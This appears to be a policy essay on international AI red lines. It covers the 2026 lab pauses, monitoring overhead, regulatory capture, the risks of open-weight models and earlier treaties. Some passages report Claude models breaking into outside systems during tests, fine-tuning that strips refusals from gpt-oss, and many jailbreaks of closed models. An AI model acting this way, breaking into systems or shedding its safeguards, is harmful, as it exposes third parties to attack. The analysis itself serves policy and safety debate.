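Anthropic's first long pause of the year came in April, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which its models train, for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's review found problems in over 10 per cent of the environments in use. In a separate security effort that spring, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished this work by early summer.

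After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. By 31 August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained closed. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two statements are compatible because "pause" can mean closing some training environments or stopping a whole model.

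The longest announced training delay came in November, when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

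Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Their absence from capability research could slow Anthropic for longer than the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. The post still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Prospectuses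 list many risks that never materialise, but the warning at least shows that the company thought delay could cost it money.

### Progress and revenue in the same months

AI continued to improve during these stops. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a capabilities index. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch calculates since September 2024.

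The index is too coarse to detect a short pause, though. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, a pause of d days that halted all progress would have left the index 14 × d / 365 points lower.

| Stop | Length | Has it ended? | Loss if all progress had halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement-learning pause, announced in August | 14 days | Yes | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI's wider pause in September | 11 days | Yes | 0.4 points |
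| OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No new date reported | Unknown |
| Anthropic's paused training environments, summer | "Several weeks" | Mostly | Unknown |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 42 days | No, planned until January | At least 1.6 points |

Epoch gave an older OpenAI model, o1, a score of 142.3 in one edition of its table and 142.7 in a later one. So even a complete two-week halt would have changed the result by little more than a routine revision does. Astra's score is also a poor measure of the pauses' effect because most of its training probably happened before them.

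WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That year included the April freeze and the summer pauses, so those stops did not prevent rapid progress. But a six-week halt at the new pace would forgo about as much progress as a twelve-week halt at the old one.

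The revenue figures are unaudited and come partly from anonymous sources. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion on 13 August, and Axios put it near $70 billion on 29 September. A rise of 75 per cent in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two reports may have used different definitions. In any case, the revenue came from models already on sale, which neither company stopped selling. The figures therefore show strong demand but are little help in estimating what the pauses cost.

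Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for its six-week delay. The company raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. However, Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

### From a few weeks to a permanent ban

The pauses so far are enough to reject the claim that even a brief halt would cripple a leading AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused briefly without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI restarted its training twice and released Astra in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November.

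A long halt can set a company back disproportionately more than a short one. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay halves the lead, while a four-month delay puts the company behind. Customers and researchers might then leave, which would slow it further. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

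The companies also chose what to stop and when, so they could spare the work they valued most. A government ban might not spare the same work. Some costs have also yet to appear. A model that starts pretraining in January will reach customers months later, so any sales Anthropic loses through the delay would be lost in 2027 or later.

Each company that paused risked losing ground to rivals that kept working, a risk that a treaty binding everyone would remove. But customers could still buy from those rivals during the pauses, and the companies only postponed their research. Under a permanent international ban, customers would have no other supplier and the research would not resume.

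The lasting safeguards that came with the pauses are a better guide to the burden of complying with a red line than the pauses themselves. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves 1 / 1.2, or 83 per cent, for the work. Over a year the company would lose the equivalent of two months of monitored work, about four times as much as in a two-week pause. The overhead varies between tasks and may fall as the methods improve.

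Anthropic has also adopted a rule that resembles a mild form of the red line on AI self-improvement. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

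If a company trained such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for 12 per cent of its time as the newest model, and a 90-day wait would do so for 75 per cent. Researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, so how much the wait slows research depends on how much more useful the new model is. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and could measure that difference by comparing its researchers' output before and after each wait.

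## Whether regulation favours large firms

OpenAI and Anthropic could survive the pauses of 2026 because customers kept paying them billions of dollars. A smaller company might not have survived the same interruption. Critics of red lines argue that safety rules in general are harder on smaller companies, and leave those that can afford them with fewer competitors.

### How a rule can protect incumbents

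The simplest way regulation can favour large firms is by imposing a fixed cost, which a firm pays whatever its size. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $5 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. A firm with revenue of $10 million would lose half of it and probably close, while a firm with revenue of $10 billion would lose 0.05%. If legislators exempted every firm with revenue below $500 million, the smaller firm would avoid the cost and the larger one would still pay it.

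| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption protects small firms but penalises those that grow just past the threshold. If a firm keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $25 million in revenue to recover the $5 million. A firm that expected its revenue to settle between $500 million and $525 million would do better to stay just below $500 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would cross that range in under four weeks, so the penalty matters mostly to slow-growing firms.

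Some costs rise with a firm's output, so they do not give large firms an advantage. OpenAI's new monitoring, for instance, would take roughly the same share of a start-up's computing power as of OpenAI's.

A large firm may even welcome a cost to itself if its rivals have to pay more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. A rule that makes the small firms' output more expensive leads them to produce less, which pushes up the price. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. In this model, if the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by

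m / (1 + e / (s(1 − k))).

Here m is the increase in what it costs a small firm to produce one more unit, and k is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities e and s measure how strongly customers and small firms respond to the price. If k = 0.6, e = 1 and s = 2, a rule that sets m at $9 raises the price by $4, and the dominant firm profits as long as its own average cost rises by less than $4. If the dominant firm has 95 per cent of the market, the price rises by only about 80 cents, because the small firms supply too little to affect it much.

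The leading AI developers compete mainly with one another, so they would gain little today by burdening start-ups. They could gain more by stopping a start-up before it became a serious rival. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs. An audit is mostly a fixed cost, and does more to discourage new firms from entering. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, accepted the theory but thought its practical uses "extremely limited", because the facts of two well-known cases did not fit it.

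In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. He argued that firms often prefer limits on new entrants to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. His examples included the American aviation regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938. ProMarket calls Stigler's general claim an exaggeration. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which even a rule that improves safety can weaken competition. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe far more easily than small innovators can. The cost of complying with the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller American banks to leave the market.

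Stigler also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than their market share would give them. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent. By the same logic, small AI developers can win exemptions.

Andreessen's comparison of AI executives to bootleggers comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), an essay by the economist Yandle. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in removing rules that cost them money. He also found that regulators like uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A regulator might therefore resist exemptions for small firms even if no large firm had lobbied against them.

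### What happened under European privacy law

In Paris, Vance cited the GDPR as a law that hurts small firms, and economists have measured some of its effects. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. They report that over a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect in May 2018, and that the rate of new apps then fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps would have included popular ones. Using a model of the market, they estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually fall by 32 per cent.

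Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) attribute most of the departures to Google instead. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that did not meet new technical requirements, which led to its first large purge of outdated apps in ten years. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total in its store fell only slightly that year.

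The decline in new apps is harder to explain away, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by about half in Apple's store. The decline began before the law took effect, which they attribute to developers anticipating it. But the law covered any app with European users, so the researchers had few unaffected apps for comparison, and the size of the effect is uncertain. In their 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers suggest that the law did some damage, but they don't show whether small developers suffered more than large ones.

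Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) measured concentration directly in *Privacy & market concentration*. They visited more than 27,000 websites repeatedly during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. One week after the law took effect, sites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers, and the market was 17 per cent more concentrated. Sites had mostly kept the large suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and dropped smaller ones.

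Both totals returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although the advertising market was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Small suppliers may have adapted, or websites may have stopped worrying because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues have more confidence in the short-run figures because the market was growing anyway.

The websites' behaviour shows how large firms could gain from regulation even if smaller firms were exempt. Customers who fear legal trouble may choose a well-known supplier because they expect it to comply. A hospital could buy its AI from the biggest developer for the same reason, even if the law did not apply to smaller ones.

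### Whether exemptions discourage growth

Under French labour law, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) examined 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with patents generally rose with size but dropped just below 50 employees. Manufacturers with 45 to 49 employees also increased their patenting less than others did when foreign demand for their products grew.

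In an economic model, the French rules have the same effect as a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7 per cent. The loss is in minor improvements, while radical inventions did not decline, apparently because a firm that is going to cross the threshold at which the rules apply wants a large gain to justify it.

AI developers near a threshold might also avoid crossing it, but the comparison with French firms has limits. Aghion and colleagues treat the French labour rules as a continuing tax on every firm above the size threshold, whereas a fixed audit fee matters less as a firm grows. An AI law whose costs rose with each new model or customer would be closer to the French case.

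### A ban compared with proof of compliance

A prohibition by itself may place no burden on a small firm. If a treaty banned AI systems that copy themselves without authorization, for example, a ten-person start-up that sells invoice-reading software built on another company's model would not have to change its product, hire a lawyer or fill in a form. The ban would restrict the companies able to build such a system, which are mostly the largest.

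The cost comes from proving compliance. If developers must show in advance that their systems will stay within the red lines, as the Beijing statement proposes, the start-up might need tests for self-replication, an outside audit and perhaps a licence. Most of these costs are fixed, so the privacy studies and the $5 million example are relevant.

Regulators could reduce the burden by letting the start-up rely on tests its supplier has already passed. The start-up would then pay little, but it would depend on a large developer for its legal position as well as its technology. Governments could also pay for the tests, or start with a cheap screening test. If screening cost $50,000 and only models that showed dangerous abilities needed the full $5 million assessment, the firm with $10 million in revenue would normally spend 0.5 per cent of its revenue on testing instead of half.

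Authorities could exempt small firms from paperwork, but exempting them from the prohibition itself would make no sense, because a system that escapes from a small laboratory can do as much harm as one that escapes from a large company. The authorities would then have to find violations by exempt firms through investigations or reports from insiders.

### Size thresholds in AI laws

Current AI laws exempt most small developers from their heaviest duties, although these laws mainly require testing and disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation and adopt a copyright policy. The European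 Commission's guidelines treat a firm that adapts someone else's model as a developer only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York amended its RAISE Act to use similar thresholds.

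A fixed compliance cost adds proportionally more to the cost of training when the regulatory threshold is lower. As a rough estimate, if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. Compliance costs of $5 million would add less than 4 per cent. At the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, training would cost about $14 million, and the same compliance costs would add 36 per cent. As chips become cheaper, smaller firms will reach both thresholds unless legislators raise them.

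Computing power and revenue are imperfect measures of danger. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would count as small under a revenue test. An efficient model could be dangerous without reaching a computing threshold. A capability threshold would fit red lines better, but somebody would have to test the models near it.

### What frontier developers have supported and opposed

Frontier developers that wanted safety rules in order to exclude rivals would have good reason to favour licensing and oppose exemptions. Sam Altman of OpenAI did ask the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be disastrous. Anthropic backed the Californian law, including its exemption.

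The companies have also opposed one another over regulation. In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Anthropic opposed a proposal in Congress that summer to block such laws for ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta refused. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. If red lines were a scheme to protect the leading laboratories, those laboratories would presumably agree on it.

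Large AI firms have given limited support to actual prohibitions. The employees who signed the Global Call did so as individuals. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would not exclude any honest competitor, and the waiting period he wants Congress to impose would apply to his own company but not to start-ups. A mandatory wait could still help whichever company was ahead when it began, because a rival that built a better model could not immediately use that model to improve its next one.

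Amodei's call for common testing standards fits the charge better. Because Anthropic already runs such tests, the standards would match Salop and Scheffman's description of a rule that can help the firm proposing it. Mistral, a much smaller developer than OpenAI or Google, joined the 2025 request for a delay to the EU's rules, as one would expect if such duties burden challengers more. But so did Airbus, which suggests that at least some of the opposition came from large companies worried about their own costs.

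## Whether capability prohibitions favour closed models over open-weight ones

A closed developer can monitor, filter and withdraw its model, but a developer that publishes the weights loses that control on release. Critics of red lines argue that a ban on dangerous capabilities would therefore stop open releases while closed ones continued. Exempting small firms would not solve this problem, because it comes from how developers release their models.

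### One threshold, two outcomes

Suppose a treaty forbids companies to release any model that would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Two companies train equally capable models, either of which could give that help if it had no safeguards. The first company keeps its model on its own servers behind filters and passes the regulator's test. The second trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and publishes the weights. People who download the model can alter it until it no longer refuses, so the regulator has to judge what it can do once altered, and the second model fails the test.

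*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows this pattern in OpenAI's releases in the summer of 2025. In July the company launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as having High capability in biology. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss after tests suggested that even an altered version would stay below High. OpenAI released the closed system despite its High rating, but a similar rating for gpt-oss might well have stopped the company from publishing the weights.

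Mistakes are also harder to correct after an open release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o because outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not withdraw the larger version of its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people download more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

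The objection applies to only some capability lines. The IDAIS cyber line would prohibit any model with the forbidden ability, whether open or closed, whereas the Global Call's ban on "uncontrolled release" would mainly affect published weights. The campaign's weapons line would also favour closed developers if regulators judged their models with the safeguards switched on. The strictest wording would therefore treat open and closed models most equally, although it would place the heaviest burden on both kinds of developer.

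### The Californian bill of 2024

The best-known fight over this objection concerned SB 1047, a bill by the Californian state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor later versions of it caused or enabled a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If somebody else altered the model, the original developer would have remained responsible for the result unless the alteration cost more than $10 million, in which case responsibility would have passed to the person who made it.

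Meta, then the main American publisher of open-weight models, said California's SB 1047 would endanger the open models that start-ups relied on. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might switch off. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. The amendment answered Li's complaint but left developers responsible for versions that others altered at low cost.

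The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell access to closed models, had also opposed it. They evidently did not expect the bill to help them against open-weight rivals more than it would burden them. Wiener later signed the Global Call, according to the list of signatories in *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*.

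SB 1047 would probably not have covered the open models that now worry its supporters. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a seventeenth of the bill's threshold and also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Open-weight developers have become good at building capable models with less computing power, so rules based on computing power mostly don't apply to them, but a threshold based on what a model can do would.

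### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open model to defend itself in July 2026, has made one of the most direct cases for open release. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI safety, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

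A result from October 2026 supports Papadatos on this point. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders could use the same model, but the people at risk here were ordinary users waiting for an update.

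Meta has become more cautious about releasing model weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. The French developer Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, argued during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act that lawmakers should regulate products instead of the underlying models. It has since released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images for other systems.

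Chinese officials defend open models as a matter of fairness between countries. Fu Cong called for more open-source software at the Security Council and said that AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game", dpa-AFX reported. However, Chinese developers have kept some models closed, including several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, both publish open models and both signed the Global Call, so they presumably do not think that every red line would end open publication. But signing committed them to nothing, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, its leading open model at the time. Its signature is better evidence that it supports limits in general than that it would hold back a model.

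Anthropic, a closed developer, has begun to cite safety as its main worry about open weights, after focusing earlier on the theft of intellectual property. It would gain customers if open rivals disappeared, so its warnings are weak evidence either way, and the tests of open models are more useful.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger version further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

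The altered model did much better in biology than the original, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available. The extra training barely improved its hacking. Neither it nor o3 completed an attack in simulated computer networks without hints.

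OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both fields. Its safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss had not reached High either, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

In this test, OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues had little specialised training data, and most of their biology tests used harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. They did not alter the rival open models as they had altered gpt-oss, so they may have underestimated those models and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added.

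Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that risk can build up when each release is compared only with the models already available. If every new open model is allowed to be 2 points more dangerous than the last, each increase looks harmless, but ten releases can add 20 points. A fixed threshold would limit the total. OpenAI effectively used both standards, since it asked whether gpt-oss was dangerous in itself and whether it added much risk beyond existing models.

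OpenAI's test shows that an open-weight developer can check its model against a capability threshold and publish the model if it passes. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. Most developers also lack OpenAI's expertise and money, so a treaty that required this kind of test would need to provide public laboratories to run it for them.

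### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An open-weight developer could also comply by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2. The best evidence that this can work for language models comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on the full collection of text and others on a version without documents on biology that could help with weapons.

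The filter first looked for suspicious terms. In the milder version, a small AI model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. This review used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The stricter version skipped the review and removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage, many of them harmless.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on questions about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 further training steps on some 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Casper and colleagues report that even the best safeguards added after training last only several hundred training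 steps when other researchers attack them.

One weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still understand and use the missing information if a user supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. They argue that a model adds little danger when a person could find the same information with the same search tool. This argument is reasonable for a single fact but weaker for a long project, where an AI system could help a novice fit hundreds of facts together.

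The models O'Brien and colleagues tested were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. The larger version of gpt-oss has about 17 times as many parameters. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data used to train it, yet it did about as well on biology tests as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, so this does not refute their finding, but it shows that a partial filter may achieve almost nothing.

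*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise method, which removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents and so discards less harmless text. The method became more effective as the models grew and withstood attempts to reverse it. But it still removes knowledge related to a danger, which covers more than the dangerous ability itself. Larger models might also learn a forbidden skill from the few examples the filter misses, and the method has not yet been tested on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

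Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best when developers remove a whole field of science. They are much less sure it would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A threshold for biological weapons could therefore allow open models that are excellent at everything except some areas of biology, while one for hacking might allow only open models that are poor at programming.

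### How soon open models would reach a threshold

A fixed capability threshold would affect closed developers first, because their models are ahead. Epoch AI measures the lead with its capabilities index and, more recently, with a separate index for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own hacking tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the general gap using data from other organisations.

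| Published | Ability measured | How far open models trail | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months | AISI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months during most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

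The average gap can understate how long open models would take to reach a particular threshold. If governments had set one at GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, open models would have taken over eight months to pass it, twice Epoch's average. GLM-5.1 just missed it in early April 2026, with 149.9, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it later that month, with 151.6. Each score also has a margin of error of several points, so a regulator could not say exactly when a model had crossed the threshold.

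OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking on 1 September 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months, counting from that date, one of them would reach that level between January and April 2027. It could take longer. AISI warns that its figures do not show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, then the best open model at hacking, was still far behind the leading American models.

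What happened next would depend on whether open-weight developers could leave the dangerous ability out. If they could not, they would have to stop at the threshold, while closed developers added safeguards and carried on. With a gap of 8 index points at the start and closed models improving by 14 points a year, the gap after t years would be

8 + 14t.

After one year the gap between open and closed models would be 22 points, almost as much as separates GPT-4 from GPT-5. Open models' lag of a few months would become permanent and keep growing, as their defenders fear. If developers could filter out the dangerous part, as seems possible for some biology, open models could keep improving in other fields and the gap need not grow.

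A capability threshold that covers only the largest open models today could soon cover models that run on home computers too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best systems had a year or less earlier.

### What users and countries would lose

Open models are often much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI's tests cost $12.50 per task with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for the closed model it matched. These are advertised prices for hacking tests, so savings on other work may differ.

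Users can also run an open model on their own machines, keep their data private and adapt the model to their needs. Safety researchers benefit because some experiments require access to the weights. The release of DeepSeek R1, for instance, let outsiders study a model close to the frontier without its developer's permission.

Under a red line, people would keep the models they had already downloaded but lose access to later, better versions. The loss would start small and grow as their models fell further behind the newest ones. A clinic that summarises letters with an existing model might hardly notice for years, while a company whose rivals use the newest closed models would notice much sooner.

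Latecomer states also have reason to want open models because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, whereas a company or its government can cut off foreign customers of a closed one. If a treaty ended open publication above a threshold, these states would depend more on American and Chinese suppliers. Guaranteed access to closed models could partly make up for this, but these states would have to rely on the government behind the guarantee to honour it.

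### Whether open models deserve stricter treatment

Supporters of capability prohibitions reply that the rules treat open models differently because those models are more dangerous. SaferAI's tests support this claim. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking tests.

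Users can get around the safeguards on closed models too. Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of ways to bypass those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each method worked on many kinds of request. A closed model's developer can fix such flaws once it knows about them, though some users may exploit them first. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could also run it without any safeguards.

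A fair rule would judge both kinds of model by what a determined stranger could get them to do. Testers would have to examine altered versions of open models, while for closed models they would try to defeat the filters and check how well the company protects its weights. Some closed models might then fail, and open models with the dangerous knowledge removed might pass. The rule would still be harder on open models in general, but only to the extent that they were easier to misuse. American policy currently tends to scrutinise closed models more. The White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly leave out open ones.

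Red lines on how AI is used would leave open-weight developers almost entirely unaffected. A ban on social scoring applies to governments that want to score their citizens, and a ban on undisclosed impersonation applies to whoever runs the chatbot. Neither stops a company from publishing a general-purpose model. If governments adopted only the campaign's six use lines, the open-weight objection would be much weaker.

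Red lines on use are harder to enforce when nobody can monitor the model. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, a use that the campaign's red lines would forbid. Authorities can prosecute people only after they have made the images. Acting afterwards would be too late for a pandemic or a self-replicating system, so campaigners also want red lines on capabilities for those dangers.

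A developer could reduce the conflict over hacking capabilities by giving vetted defenders early access to the model, so they can fix software flaws before it publishes the weights. The delay would protect users only if the fixes reached their computers before publication, and a slow regulator could turn the delay into a ban. This approach would work less well for biology, because people can update software in weeks but have no comparable way to protect themselves against a new virus.

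## Whether earlier treaties froze the advantage of the leading powers

A capability threshold could hold open-weight developers behind closed ones permanently, and latecomer states fear being held behind the leading powers in the same way. Earlier treaties differed widely in how they affected the ranking of states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five countries keep weapons that the other members renounced. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons impose the same bans on every member, and the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra time and money to comply.

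### Five nuclear powers and everyone else

UNODA's text of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition. Article I forbids them to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Article II forbids all other members to acquire the weapons, and Article III requires only those members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

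In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

These duties are not equally precise. The original non-nuclear members had to start negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days and bring them into force within another 18 months. Article VI has no deadline and no target for warheads. Adding either by amendment would require the consent of all five nuclear powers.

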